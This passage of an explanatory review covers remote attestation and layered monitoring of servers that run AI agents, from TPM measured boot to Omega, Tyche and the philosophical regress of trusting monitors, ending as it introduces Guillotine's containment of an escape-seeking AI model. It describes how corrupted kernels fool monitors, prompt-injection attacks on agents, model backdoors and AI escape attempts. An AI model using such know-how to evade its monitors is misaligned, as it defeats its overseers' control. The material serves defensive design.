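The altered kernel can still falsify later measurements, for example by loading an altered monitoring service and submitting the good measurement $m_S$. The record is therefore accurate up to and including the first bad stage, and that stage's measurement is enough to make the final value wrong. This is the same induction as Arbaugh and Farber's, and its first case is still unproved. If the firmware is corrupt, it can submit $m_B$ while loading something else, and every later value will look correct.

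A real start-up has more stages. In the system that Thomas and colleagues built, four programs submit nine measurements to five registers. The firmware records its own security configuration and a small program called the shim, which is needed because standard firmware accepts only a first program signed by Microsoft. The shim records the boot loader, which records the kernel, the initial file system and the arguments it passes on. A script then records the program that manages system services and the rules of two kernel security modules. No outside input reaches the machine during these stages, so an attacker cannot corrupt them by sending crafted data.

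### The signed report and the appraiser's comparison

The altered kernel still starts and runs, and somebody has to look at the register to find out.

The appraiser first sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The TPM signs the nonce together with the current register values, using a private key that only it can use. The appraiser then checks the signature against the TPM's public key, which rules out a report forged by other software. It also checks that the nonce is the one it just sent, which rules out an old report that an attacker saved when the register values were still good. Finally, it compares the register values with known good ones. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, calls the appraiser the "verifier" and the known good values "reference values".

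Those values take work to maintain because every legitimate kernel update changes the final hash, and a single hash doesn't show which component changed. Thomas and colleagues warn that an attestation covering the whole system with one opaque value becomes unmanageable once administrators update components separately.

A more serious limit is that the register values describe the server's start-up, not its present state. If the server started on Monday and the operator requests a report on Thursday, the report carries a fresh nonce but Monday's register values. To show the present state of the kernel and the monitoring service, something on the server has to measure them as they run and include the results in the signed evidence. Layered attestation combines measurements of several layers, with lower layers measuring higher ones, and the order of the measurements matters a good deal.

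### Recent or deep

Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, worked out what a round of such measurements proves. The attacker in Rowe's model can corrupt any component except the root at any time, and can repair it again to pass a check. Rowe excludes the root because no measurement would mean anything if the root were corrupt, and states that excluding it does not imply it is immune.

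The theorem uses a definition of what a measurement depends on. For a component $t$, let $D^1(t)$ contain every component that measures $t$ and everything those measurers need to run properly. Let $D^2(t)$ be the union of $D^1(s)$ over all $s$ in $D^1(t)$. The notation $\mathsf{ms}(a,b)$ means "$a$ measures $b$", $\mathsf{cor}(a)$ means "the attacker corrupts $a$", and $\prec$ means "happens before".

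Rowe's conditions are these:

- Every component's measurements trace back to the root, and no component depends on itself, whether directly or through others.
- A measurement indicates corruption exactly when the target is corrupt and both the measurer and everything it relies on are sound. In all other cases the result looks good.
- Before the measurement $e$ of the target $t$, some component has already measured every member of $D^1(t)$. The root itself does not perform $e$.
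- None of the measurements indicates corruption.

If $t$ was nevertheless corrupt at $e$, then at least one of two things happened:

$$\text{recent:}\quad \mathsf{ms}(o',o)\prec\mathsf{cor}(o)\prec e\quad\text{for some } o \text{ in } D^1(t) \text{ and some measurer } o' \text{ of } o$$

$$\text{deep:}\quad \mathsf{cor}(o)\prec e\quad\text{for some } o \text{ in } D^2(t)$$

If the firmware on the example server acts as the root, it measures the hardware feature's own code at start-up. The hardware feature then measures the running kernel, and the kernel measures the monitoring service. If all the results look good but the service is corrupt, the kernel must have been corrupt when it measured the service, because a sound kernel would have reported the problem. Either the attacker corrupted the kernel in the moment after the hardware feature measured it, which is the recent case, or the kernel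 was already corrupt at that point, which is the deep case. In the deep case, the hardware feature must have been corrupt too, because a sound one would have reported the corrupt kernel.

If the order is reversed, so that the kernel measures the service before the hardware feature measures the kernel, the attacker doesn't have to break in quickly. The attacker can corrupt the kernel on Monday night and leave it that way. On Thursday the corrupt kernel reports that the service is sound, and the attacker then restores the kernel before the hardware feature inspects it. Both measurements look good, though the attacker never touched the hardware feature. Only the repair has to be quick, and Rowe thinks this is probably easier than a quick break-in, because the attacker already has control and only needs to undo a change.

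"Recent" means "since the component's own last measurement", which may have been long ago. If the firmware measured the hardware feature's code on Monday and an attacker corrupted that code on Tuesday, Thursday's round will not reveal the corruption. The appraiser can limit the time since the kernel's last measurement by rejecting any round that takes too long, but a layer measured only at start-up could have been corrupted at any time since the last restart.

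The theorem does not establish how hard a deep corruption is. It is useful when the designer has arranged the layers so that deeper ones are harder to attack, for example by putting a measurer outside the virtual machine it measures. Its assumption about accuracy is also optimistic, and Rowe describes the results as the strongest one could expect from any measurement system. Real measurers inspect only part of their target. HyperCheck, for instance, leaves out data that changes in normal operation, so a rootkit that alters only such data could go undetected even if it is neither recent nor deep.

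The appraiser must also determine the order in which the server took its measurements, which a TPM register alone does not show. If all components submit to one register, a corrupt kernel can submit values that appear to come from the hardware feature, in whatever order looks right. Giving each component its own register prevents this, but the signed report then does not show which register changed first. Rowe solves this by nesting the reports. The TPM signs the lower layer's results, and the upper layer must submit that signed report to its own register before adding its own results.

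Even this shows only the order in which components recorded their results, since a component could take a measurement early and submit it late. Rowe therefore assumes that a sound component submits only its latest measurement, and that it measures again whenever a layer beneath it has done so. Strict access rules in the operating system can enforce this, but Rowe expects this to be difficult on an ordinary system that lacks them. Under these assumptions, good evidence in the right nested form means that either the measurements ran from the bottom up or the attacker made a recent or deep corruption. Both halves of the work also appeared separately, as *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement* (2016) and *Bundling Evidence for Layered Attestation*.

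Evidence also needs protection while it is being passed on. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) considers a lower component that measures a higher one correctly, then relies on that higher component to pass on the result. If the higher component is corrupt, it can replace the result with a good one. On the example server, the hardware feature's finding about the kernel must therefore be signed before the kernel handles it. Copilot avoided this problem by sending its findings over a separate cable.

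### A complete system that filters messages

Thomas and colleagues, including Rowe, turned these principles into a working system. They describe attestation as a game in which the attacker can corrupt, replace or repair components, and the attestation system can take measurements and combine them in a set order. The attacker wins if the appraiser approves a corrupt system. An attestation system would always win if it never approved anything or if nobody could corrupt the machine, but neither case is useful. The designers therefore have to say which attackers they expect to beat.

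Their example is a computer between two networks that passes email from the more restricted one to the more open one. Four programs handle each message in turn. One takes it in, one rewrites its headers, one decides whether it may leave, and one sends it out. No message may skip a step, and nobody may change the files that contain the rewriting and filtering rules. Much like the monitoring service on the example server, the filter inspects what passes and blocks some of it. An attacker who could replace it with a more lenient program would not need to attack anything else.

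At the bottom of the system, the firmware and the TPM record the start-up. Above them, two modules in the Linux kernel enforce fixed rules. SELinux controls which program may read, write or start what, even for a user with administrator rights. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes a program's file before the program starts and blocks it if the hash is wrong. LKIM then re-measures the kernel while it runs. It examines the kernel's code, the system call table and other places where the kernel stores the addresses of its functions. The theory is that an intruder may get in through any flaw but can stay only by altering one of a fairly limited set of things. At the top, small programs hash the four message programs and their rule files. An attestation manager collects all the results, and the TPM signs them.

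Thomas and colleagues distilled their design into five maxims:

1. *Let the attested properties depend only on a small, predictable part of the system that one can measure.* SELinux keeps all other software away from the message programs and their directories, so the appraiser can ignore it.
2. *Re-measure long-lived services that handle untrusted input, or make them short-lived.* The system starts new processes for every message, so a malicious message can corrupt only the processes that handle it. Restarting the kernel for each message is impractical, so LKIM re-measures it.
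3. *Do not let attestation depend on a secret that a brief corruption could expose.* An intruder who copies a signing key from memory can go on using it long after the intrusion is over.
4. *Every attestation must show that it came from uncorrupted attestation software on a properly started system.* The TPM uses the signing key only while the five start-up registers hold the expected values. A machine that started with a different kernel cannot sign at all.
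5. *Keep dependencies free of loops, and measure lower layers first.* This is Rowe's theorem as a design rule.

The second maxim applies to the example server, where the monitoring service runs for days and reads tool calls that may contain text from hostile web pages. An operator who followed the maxim would start a new process to judge each call, so that a hostile page in one call could not affect how the service judges the next call.

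### What the tests found, and what they left out

The team recorded good values during one start-up, then altered the measured items one at a time, restarting after each change. The TPM did not release the signing key after any of these restarts. They loaded a publicly available malicious module into the running kernel, and the next LKIM check detected it. They also swapped each of the message programs for a malicious version. Attestation detected every change that they left in place, and IMA prevented the altered programs from starting. They did not test replayed or forged evidence, but argue that the nonce and the protected key would make both attacks fail.

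A second, formal analysis used a program to search for every way an attacker could insert corruptions and repairs between the measurements and still obtain approval. As the team expected, the program found some when the attacker was unrestricted. The team then excluded attackers who can alter the firmware, attackers who can change the security rules without first corrupting the kernel, attackers fast enough to corrupt a component during a round, and attackers who tailor their methods to the attestation system itself. With all four excluded, the search found none. Dropping any one of these restrictions lets the attacker succeed. The analysis identifies precisely what the design depends on, but it is only as good as its model, which assumes that a sound measurer never misses anything.

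Attestation slowed the system slightly. With a round of attestation every 15 seconds, it processed 82,956 messages in ten minutes, 1.3 per cent fewer than the 84,060 it processed without attestation. Creating processes took 4.3 per cent longer, and compiling a Linux kernel took 2.3 per cent longer. The team used a software emulation of a TPM, so the figures leave out any delay from a physical one.

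A single round took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM used 5.05. An attacker who waits until LKIM has finished inspecting the kernel therefore has less than half a second to corrupt it before the round ends. Because attestation only detects corruption, it protects best when somebody waits for the result. The operator of the example server could withhold a password or a payment authorisation from the agent until a fresh round found no corruption, which would add a delay of five or six seconds each time.

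Thomas and colleagues had to exclude attackers who tailor their methods to the attestation system because of two shortcomings, which they trace to the standard software they had to work with. The first is that the system relies on the kernel to help monitor itself. LKIM gets its information about the kernel through an interface that the kernel provides, so a rootkit written with LKIM in mind could supply false answers. IMA, which checks that the real LKIM is running, is also part of that kernel. The team showed that a corrupted kernel can disable IMA, after which an intruder could replace LKIM with a dummy that always reports good results. Petroni and colleagues found the same weakness in the rootkit detectors of 2004. Older versions of LKIM avoided it by running in a separate virtual machine with read-only access to the kernel's memory, but they depended on the Xen hypervisor, which few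 Linux systems now use in this way. Thomas and colleagues recommend a new version for a widely available hypervisor.

The other shortcoming concerns the signing key. The key stays inside the TPM, but the TPM also has to verify that a request to sign comes from the attestation software. TPMs can label commands by their source, but Linux has no standard way for programs to use the labels the design needs, so the team had to let the signing program identify itself with a secret stored in a file. An intruder who briefly controls the kernel can read that secret and keep using it after removing all other traces, which is what the third maxim warns against. The team recommends adding support for the labels to Linux and SELinux.

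The part of the chain nearest the hardware works as intended. The hardest link to secure is between start-up and the running kernel, where the evidence has to come from software on the same machine.

### A shorter chain on AMD processors

Thomas and colleagues also sketched two variants but did not build them. In one, a separate machine appraises a group of workstations that handle sensitive documents and issues each a short-lived certificate. They suggested that it may be enough for an administrator to check the appraiser manually at each restart.

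The other variant replaces the TPM with SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD server processors that runs a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and prevents the hypervisor from altering it. At launch, a security processor hashes the machine's initial memory and settings. It can later sign that hash together with a public key that the virtual machine supplies, which shows the appraiser that this virtual machine controls the key. The appraiser no longer needs to consider the server's start-up sequence, so the chain of trust is much shorter.

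SEV-SNP also offers four privilege levels inside the virtual machine, with level 0 the most privileged, and these could remove both shortcomings. The kernel would run at level 2. LKIM would run at level 3, where it could read the kernel's memory but not change it, and software at level 0 would keep the kernel out of LKIM's memory. The signing keys would be at level 1, where neither the kernel nor LKIM could access them. The monitor would have less privilege than the kernel it watches, but a third component can provide the two things it needs, memory that the kernel cannot write to and an independent view of the kernel.

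The hardware doesn't fix flaws in the software it runs. Linux in a confidential virtual machine is as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else, so the kernel still needs to be re-measured. Thomas and colleagues were also unsure whether such a machine can keep secrets from one launch to the next, so they treat each launch as a new machine whose keys must be certified again.

### Omega and AI agents

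Omega, a research platform that appeared in December 2025, applies the same approach to AI agents in the cloud. It runs many agents inside a single confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. This virtual machine is connected to an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, which has similar protections and runs the language model.

Its threat model covers four kinds of attacker. The cloud provider may try to read memory or launch an altered virtual machine. A supplier may deliver a model with a hidden backdoor. One agent may try to reach another's data. Outsiders may plant instructions in material an agent reads, or offer it malicious tools. The design treats storage as untrusted and encrypts what it writes there. It relies on the protections of both processors and on the systems their makers use to vouch for them, so the chain ends in two hardware roots from two companies.

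A small program called the trusted monitor runs at level 0. The hardware measures it before launch, and the security processor includes the monitor's hash in its signed report. The trusted monitor contains a software TPM, which records the virtual machine's firmware, then the Linux-based platform that manages the agents, then the orchestrator that runs them. Omega also compares the firmware and the platform with known good values and halts if either doesn't match, whereas measured start-up only records. The agents run at level 2, cannot access the network directly, and must send every tool call through the orchestrator, which checks it against a written policy.

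In the running example, the policy check in the orchestrator is the monitoring service. The trusted monitor measures the software above it when that software loads, and keeps the agents out of the memory that the policy check depends on. It never evaluates an agent's behaviour. Unlike the system that Thomas and colleagues built, Omega has no counterpart to LKIM, so its evidence about the kernel on Thursday is Monday's measurement plus the argument that isolation has kept attackers out since.

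Omega's report to the user identifies the platform, the agent's code, the model, the policy, the user's request and the result. Its developers used an automated prover to show that if a user accepts a report, the result came from a genuine Omega installation. The proof assumes that the hardware's own reports are correct.

| Operation in Omega | Measured or estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Attesting the platform | 8.3 seconds |
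| Attesting the language model | 15.6 seconds |
| Attesting an agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Attesting a request and its result | About 0.2 seconds |
| Checking one tool call against the policy | About 40 milliseconds, under 2.5 per cent of the time for a model response |
| Each step of an agent's task, compared with ordinary virtual machines | 7 per cent slower on average |
| Each step, compared with containers | 36 per cent slower on average |
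| Switching between privilege levels (estimate) | At most 0.03 per cent of a task's total time |

Attestation for a first request would take about 26 seconds without saved results, but Omega can reuse most of that work. Omega was 5 to 20 per cent faster per step than a setup that gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine.

These figures come from performance tests that did not include the two features that tie Omega to a hardware root. The prototype lacked isolation by privilege level, and the developers ran the tests without the measured start-up. They timed a switch between levels separately and calculated what it would add.

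Omega's most striking security result depends little on the hardware root. The developers tested five types of attack, such as sending out private data or repeating a purchase, by planting malicious instructions in the agents' context. Without a policy, the attacks succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of attempts. With a policy, none succeeded, although stopping one of the five types depended on the user refusing to confirm the action. Because the developers wrote a policy to fit each type of attack, the result is weak evidence of protection against attacks that nobody foresaw. None of the attacks touched the kernel or the firmware, so the same policy check on an unprotected server would presumably have stopped them just as well. The hardware root matters when an attacker tries to remove or replace the policy check.

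### A monitor directly on the hardware

*Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) places a small monitor beneath the hypervisor, alone at the machine's highest privilege level. The monitor divides the server's memory, processor cores and devices among separate domains, each of which can divide its share further. In one example, a user wants to keep prompts private, a model owner wants to keep the model's weights secret, and neither trusts the cloud provider. Running a language model under these conditions was 2 per cent slower than on ordinary Linux.

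Tyche's attestation has two parts. First, a TPM attests to the start-up and to Tyche's public key, which shows that a known version of Tyche controls a particular machine. Tyche then signs a description of which resources each domain can access. The appraiser trusts that description because of the TPM's attestation, so the chain of trust ends in the TPM. Tyche needs no confidential-computing features in the processor, so it can run on widely available hardware, but it lacks the memory encryption they provide. Ghosn and colleagues count the cloud provider among the attackers but exclude physical attacks, such as reading the memory chips directly, even though the provider has physical access to the server.

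## The view that the problem only moves down

Tyche's chain of trust ends in a TPM and Omega's in two processors. On one view, some component was bound to go unchecked, because adding a lower monitor only changes which one.

*Securing Virtualization*, Wang's 2012 doctoral dissertation, describes this problem in hypervisors. The traditional way to secure a layer is to put something one layer below it, but Wang treats the hypervisor as the lowest and most privileged layer in the system. If an engineer adds a second hypervisor beneath the first, the second becomes the lowest layer, and the engineer has to secure that one too.

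*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), a Nobel lecture in economics, contrasts two ancient attitudes to the worry that guards need guarding themselves. The Roman poet Juvenal suggested that a husband gains nothing by putting his wife under guard, because he can't trust the guards either. Plato, about five centuries earlier, thought it absurd that the guardians of a city should need oversight. Engineers who end the chain in hardware take Plato's side, since they want a guardian good enough to need no oversight.

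### The argument in premises

Juvenal's side of the dispute, applied to a machine, needs four premises:

1. An operator has good reason to rely on a component only if some monitor supplies evidence that the component is sound.
2. A monitor's evidence gives the operator good reason only if the operator also has good reason to rely on the monitor.
3. No component can supply the evidence for its own soundness, whether directly or through other components that depend on its evidence.
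4. The system has a finite number of components.

Suppose the operator has good reason to rely on the monitoring service. By premise 1, some monitor supplies evidence about the service, and by premise 2, the operator has good reason to rely on that monitor too. The same reasoning applies to that monitor, and then to the next. By premise 4, this chain must eventually return to a component already in it, which premise 3 rules out. So the operator has no good reason to rely on the service, or on anything else in the machine.

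Anyone who finds that conclusion too strong has to reject a premise. Premise 4 is clearly true of a server, and premise 2 holds for the same reason that a "healthy" message from a captured service is no evidence of its health, which leaves premises 1 and 3. Engineers who favour a hardware root deny premise 1 for one component, because they think fixed code, isolation and a protected key are good reasons to trust that component without a monitor. Those who favour mutual checks deny premise 3.

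Wang also denied premise 1. Wang's system HyperSafe hardens the hypervisor from within instead of watching it. It locks the memory that holds the hypervisor's code and limits where the hypervisor's calls can lead. Wang preferred this to HyperCheck because HyperCheck can detect a violation only after it has happened.

### A loop or an unwatched component

Premise 4 does its work through a short proof. Write $a\to b$ for "$b$ watches $a$". Suppose a system has $n$ components and each has at least one watcher inside the system. Start with any component $c_1$, pick one of its watchers as $c_2$, pick a watcher of $c_2$ as $c_3$, and continue until the list has $n+1$ entries:

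$$c_1\to c_2\to c_3\to\cdots\to c_{n+1}$$

The system has only $n$ components, so at least one of them appears twice. Say $c_i=c_j$, with $i<j$. Then

$$c_i\to c_{i+1}\to\cdots\to c_j=c_i$$

is a loop. If $j=i+1$, the component watches itself. A finite system in which every component has a watcher therefore contains a loop, and a system without loops contains at least one component that nothing watches.

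In the running example, the monitoring service watches the agent, the kernel component watches the service, and the hardware feature watches the kernel component. With only these four components, any watcher for the hardware feature would have to be one of them. The designer can leave the hardware feature unwatched, have it watch itself (self-monitoring), or have a component above it, such as the kernel component, watch it, which forms a circle.

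Adding a co-processor, or any other component, beneath the hardware feature raises $n$ from four to five, and the proof still holds. Copilot reported to a laptop, so the laptop counts as a component, and so does the administrator who reads its screen. Rowe's theorem about layered measurements requires that no component depend on itself, so Rowe had to include a root that nothing measures.

The proof is only about the number of links in the chain. It doesn't show that an unwatched component is unsound or that a loop is worthless, so a person could accept all of it and still think that some ways of ending the chain are much better than others.

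### Three ways for a justification to end

Beliefs raise the same problem. A person justifies one belief by citing another, which needs justification too. Ancient sceptics argued that every attempt to complete the justification ends in an infinite series, a circle or a bare hypothesis. These three options are now known as Agrippa's trilemma. *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement* points out that the three objections only work together. For example, an engineer who hears that a chain of monitors can't go on for ever may reply that it closes in a circle. If the engineer is then told that a circle proves nothing, they may reply that the chain rests on a root.

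| End of the justification | Name in philosophy | Counterpart in a machine | Main difficulty for an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless series | Infinitism | A new monitor beneath every monitor | A machine has finitely many parts |
| Circle | Coherentism | Components that check one another | An attacker who controls the whole circle can make every report agree |
| Assumption | Foundationalism | A root of trust | Someone has to give a reason for trusting the root that no monitor supplies |

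The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* uses an analogy to show what seems wrong with an endless series. Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows it from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain is finite, the last lender gives away their own sugar and ends up one bag short. If the chain never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar and nobody has lost one. Credibility works similarly in a chain of monitors. The credibility of the service's reports depends on that of the kernel component's reports, which depends in turn on the hardware feature, so something at the end must have credibility of its own.

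Some philosophers think an endless series is harmless. Ricki Bliss, whose work the same entry discusses, argues that each member of such a series is fully explained by the next, and that the only thing left unexplained is why the series contains anything at all. An operator, however, can't leave the question about the whole chain open, because an attacker who controlled every layer of a machine could still have each component report that the one above it is sound. The operator needs to know whether any of those reports can be trusted.

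Bonjour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, divides the third ending in two. The series may stop at beliefs that have no justification, or at beliefs whose justification doesn't come from other beliefs. Bonjour thinks the first kind of stop is arbitrary and can't justify anything. Howard-Snyder and Coffman, in *Three Arguments Against Foundationalism*, define a basic belief as one of the second kind, so a belief with no justification isn't basic on their definition. NIST's two definitions of a root of trust differ in much the same way, since one describes a position and the other a quality.

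### Unmonitored and self-monitored

The last component in a chain of monitoring doesn't have to monitor itself. Bonjour quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who made the equivalent point about beliefs. Quinton wrote that the beliefs that end a regress need not "somehow justify themselves", as long as they don't owe their justification to any other belief. Similarly, an unmonitored component has no monitor reporting on it, while a self-monitored component reports on itself. People who say that a hardware root "just monitors itself" confuse the two.

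How much does an operator gain by replacing one with the other? Suppose the operator puts the chance that an attacker controls the monitoring service today at 2 per cent, and the chance for the hardware feature at 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that a sound watcher always notices a corrupt target. If the service watches itself, its capture goes unnoticed, so the chance of an unnoticed capture is 2 per cent. With the kernel component and the hardware feature in place, an attacker can hold the service unnoticed only by also holding both of them. Writing $S$, $K$ and $H$ for the capture of the service, the kernel component and the hardware feature,

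$$P(S\text{ and }K\text{ and }H)\le P(H)=0.001$$

The chance of an unnoticed capture has fallen to at most a twentieth of what it was, even if the three captures are not independent.

If the hardware feature also sends a message that it is sound, the bound remains 0.1 per cent. At the bottom of the chain, an unmonitored component therefore gives the operator no better probability than the same component with a self-report. All of the improvement came from putting a component with a lower chance of capture last.

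The unmonitored version may still be preferable, because an operator who sees every check pass, including the root's report on itself, may stop asking about the root. Without the self-report, it is clear that the 0.1 per cent did not come from a monitor and that somebody has to defend it. If the true figure were 3 per cent, the chain would not guarantee any improvement on the original 2 per cent. It could even leave the operator worse off if it added a component that an attacker could use to control everything above it.

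Relying on self-reports can also lead to bootstrapping, in which a person uses a source's own outputs to conclude that the source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that many philosophical accounts allow this because they let a person gain knowledge from a source before knowing that it is reliable, which seems to make knowledge too easy. An operator who accepts the hardware feature's report about itself makes this mistake. Requiring knowledge of the source's reliability first would prevent it, but that raises an old puzzle about how anyone could start to gain knowledge. For the operator, every monitor would need another monitor, and the checking would never end.

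### *Turtles All the Way Down*

*Turtles All The Way Down* (McCune, Perrig and colleagues, 2007) describes the regress as it affects a person who has several devices and no reason to trust any of them more than the others. The title comes from a story about an old lady who says the world rests on a giant tortoise and, when asked what the tortoise stands on, replies that it's turtles all the way down. Remote attestation lets one device, such as a phone, verify another, such as a laptop. But the phone may itself carry malware, so something has to check it too, and the user faces an "endless loop of trust dependencies".

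McCune and colleagues' main example is online banking. The customer's computer sends the bank an attestation, and the bank's server finds unapproved software. The server can refuse service, but it can't safely tell the customer why, because the malware controls the customer's screen and can display a message that the check succeeded. The researchers considered having the bank text or call the customer, but an attacker could imitate either. An operator who reads "attestation passed" on an office laptop has the same problem, even if the server and the appraiser are both sound.

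Attestation to somebody else's machine has another drawback, since it reveals the attesting computer's identity and software. McCune and colleagues concluded that users should verify their own computers directly. They ruled out letting a computer verify itself because that would be self-monitoring. A trustworthy subsystem inside every device would avoid that problem but would still need a way to show users the result. Secure displays and buttons could make the subsystem larger and more expensive, and every manufacturer might design them differently.

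They proposed a single external device, the iTurtle, which the user would treat as "axiomatically trustworthy", meaning that its soundness is a starting assumption. It should have these properties:

- Its software is small enough for a formal proof or a manual audit. It holds no cryptographic secrets, because those would require key management and special tamper-resistant hardware.
- It uses ordinary mass-produced hardware, whose design faults engineers have mostly removed or learned to work around.
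- It connects by a cable, probably USB, so that the user can see which machine it is checking.
- It shows the result so simply that an untrained person can read it, for example with a red or green light.
- It is small, light and rugged enough to carry on a key ring.

Some of these properties conflict. Without cryptography, the iTurtle can't authenticate the machine at the other end of the cable. It also can't obtain a list of known good software from a trusted source securely enough. It could instead assume that each computer is sound at the first check and look for later changes, as Copilot did. But then the user has to tell it about every legitimate update, or it will treat the update as an attack.

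The list of good values is itself a problem. Many attestation schemes define a computer's configuration as everything it has loaded since the last restart, and the order of loading counts. With only ten installed programs, the number of possible configurations is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\frac{10!}{(10-k)!}=9{,}864{,}101$$

and a small device has to decide which of them deserve a green light. McCune and colleagues saw a semantic gap here, between a list of program identities and the vague idea of trust.

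"Turtles All the Way Down" then asks how the user can trust the iTurtle. The user can't verify it directly, so its manufacturer or an outside body has to certify it. Certification needs a standard, and the paper cites the TPM as evidence that a complicated standard makes certification difficult. It concludes that "there are no satisfactory answers to this question today". The paper also offers no good way for a user to detect a compromised iTurtle, because the design avoids tamper-evident hardware to keep the device simple.

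The user can't verify either the iTurtle or the laptop, but it is more reasonable to assume that the iTurtle is sound. The laptop runs a large collection of programs and is exposed to the internet all day, while the iTurtle runs one small program and spends most of its time in a pocket. An attacker can reach it only by hand or through the cable. The cable is a real weakness, though, because the device is meant to connect to machines that may be infected. McCune and colleagues proposed a design and did not report a working one, so their paper doesn't show how well it would resist attack.

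### Thompson and the tools that build a monitor

A small program is easy to audit only if the auditor reads what the machine runs. People write programs as source code, which a compiler translates into machine code. Thompson (1984) argued in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that inspecting the source doesn't establish trust in a program if nobody has checked the tools that built it. A corrupt compiler can add behavior that isn't in the source. The compiler is also a program built by some tool, so reading the compiler's source doesn't rule out corruption in that tool.

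Thompson's point applies to any program that handles other programs, down to microcode, the instructions inside the processor that carry out machine code. Planted faults are harder to detect at lower levels, and Thompson thought a well-placed one in microcode would be almost impossible to find. Adding monitors at lower levels moves the final unchecked assumption towards the levels where faults are hardest to find, which matters for the separate dispute over whether anyone can audit hardware.

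The argument adds a second set of dependencies to the running example. The monitoring service depends on whatever built it as well as whatever watches it, and a diagram of the server's layers shows only the second kind of dependency. A hash check won't detect a service that was corrupt when it left the compiler, because the operator computed the known good value from that corrupt version. If one compiler built the service, the kernel component and the hardware feature's firmware, a fault in that compiler could affect all three at once. The hardware feature is then at least as likely to be corrupt as its compiler is to have corrupted it.

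Thompson showed that a compiler can add a fault that doesn't appear in the source, but not how often to expect one. Reading the source still finds the faults that are there, and an attacker who wants to avoid detection then has to reach the build tools, which is harder. An engineer can also check the machine code directly. Nemati extended the proof of a small hypervisor to its machine code, which removes much of the need to trust the compiler, although the processor and the proof-checking tools must still be trusted. Diverse double-compiling provides another check by comparing the output of independent compilers.

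Thompson's broadest claim is that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves. No operator meets that standard, and it rules out the agent, the service and the kernel equally, so it doesn't help decide which of them to rely on. The lecture's subtitle is more useful because it suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting any statement about it.

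### What supports the last assumption

Suppose an engineer accepts all this but still ends the chain in a TPM because of how it is built. Bonjour has an argument against this kind of answer. Call the feature that qualifies something as a stopping point $\varphi$. The stop is only reasonable if two premises have support of their own:

1. This particular item has $\varphi$.
2. Items that have $\varphi$ are very likely to be sound (or, in Bonjour's case, true).

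At least one of the two must be a claim about the world that needs evidence, and for a TPM both are. The supposed foundation therefore rests on further claims, and the regress continues.

Philosophers can offer better candidates for a foundation than engineers can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* mentions beliefs such as "I have a headache", which don't seem to need support from anything else. Nobody is directly aware of a chip in the way they are aware of their own headache.

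The first premise turned out to be difficult to meet in practice. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, a paper from about the same time as the iTurtle proposal, Parno asked how a user could come to trust the TPM in a particular computer. The manufacturer's certificate shows that a key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not that this TPM is inside that computer. Without other information, the user has to rely on what the computer reports about which TPM it contains, and malware could falsify that report.

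Parno modeled the situation in formal logic, assuming that the user vouches for the computer's physical security and that a TPM inside a physically secure computer is trustworthy. Parno then added a rule that the user accepts the computer's report about its TPM, along with malware that exploits this rule. Together, these assumptions implied that the same computer was both trusted and untrusted. The added rule is at fault because it lets the computer monitor itself, which the hardware root was supposed to end.

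Removing the malware first would fix the problem, but the user wanted the TPM in order to find malware. Parno also considered a socket or a button wired directly to the TPM, and a code that the manufacturer prints on the case to identify the TPM inside. He found no fully satisfactory option that worked with existing hardware, and left the problem open. Relying on the printed code also means trusting whoever printed it and assuming that nobody has covered it up. The operator in the running example may rent the server and never see the case that carries the code.

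One reply is that the two premises only have to be true, and nobody needs a reason to believe them. On this view, the operator is safe if the TPM is genuine and sound. BonJour discusses the philosophical version of this reply and compares a person whose beliefs are reliable, but who has no reason to think so, to a thermometer. An outsider who knows the thermometer is reliable can learn from it, but the person still has no reason to trust their own beliefs. An operator in the same position might be safe and still have no basis for deciding whether to let the agent handle payments.

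A better reply is that the regress continues, but some stopping points are better than others. By Wang's figures, the hypervisor Xen had about 230,000 lines of source code and KVM only about 36,000, but KVM also relies on a complete host operating system, whose large kernel becomes part of the trusted computing base. Someone who claims to trust only KVM is also trusting that kernel without saying so. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines and comes with a formal proof that it conforms to its specification. Anyone who relies on seL4 still assumes that the processor works and that the specification requires the right things, but they can write those assumptions down and look for evidence for each.

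Stating an assumption also shows what depends on it. Thomas and colleagues listed the attackers they excluded, so they could drop one restriction at a time and see which attacks became possible. Operators who have never written such a list can't do that, and won't know which news about a faulty chip or a stolen signing key should worry them.

The regress argument therefore shows that monitors alone can't give an operator good reason to trust a machine. An operator can still reasonably rely on a small, stated assumption supported by other evidence, because premise 1 was wrong to count only a monitor's reports as evidence. A proof, an audit or a manufacturer's certificate also counts, although each depends on the people who produced it. Parno likewise began by assuming that the user "already trusts someone or something".

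## The view that the root lies outside the machine

Many of the chains described so far end with a person. An administrator reads the output on Copilot's laptop and decides whether a changed kernel means a rootkit or a new driver, and Thomas and colleagues suggested that somebody could check the appraiser by hand at each restart. Some designers base the whole system on this principle. People make the last check, backed by physical barriers and institutions such as regulators, and the hardware only supplies evidence and carries out their decisions.

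Proponents of this view argue that people and physical barriers are better than a chip as the last component in a chain of oversight. Software can't rewrite a person or a severed cable, and the operator may have reasons to rely on either that don't come from a monitor. The small device that McCune and colleagues wanted users to carry on a key ring was a step in this direction, though it was still a computer. The proof that every finite system contains either a loop or a component that nothing watches still applies when people are added, because an administrator also counts as a component.

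### Guillotine's four levels

*Guillotine*, by Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), is the fullest design of this kind for AI. They assume the attacker is the trained AI model itself, which may study the machine it runs on to find a way out or try to improve its own code. Guillotine has four levels. Mickens and colleagues call them all hypervisors, although only the software level is one in the usual sense.

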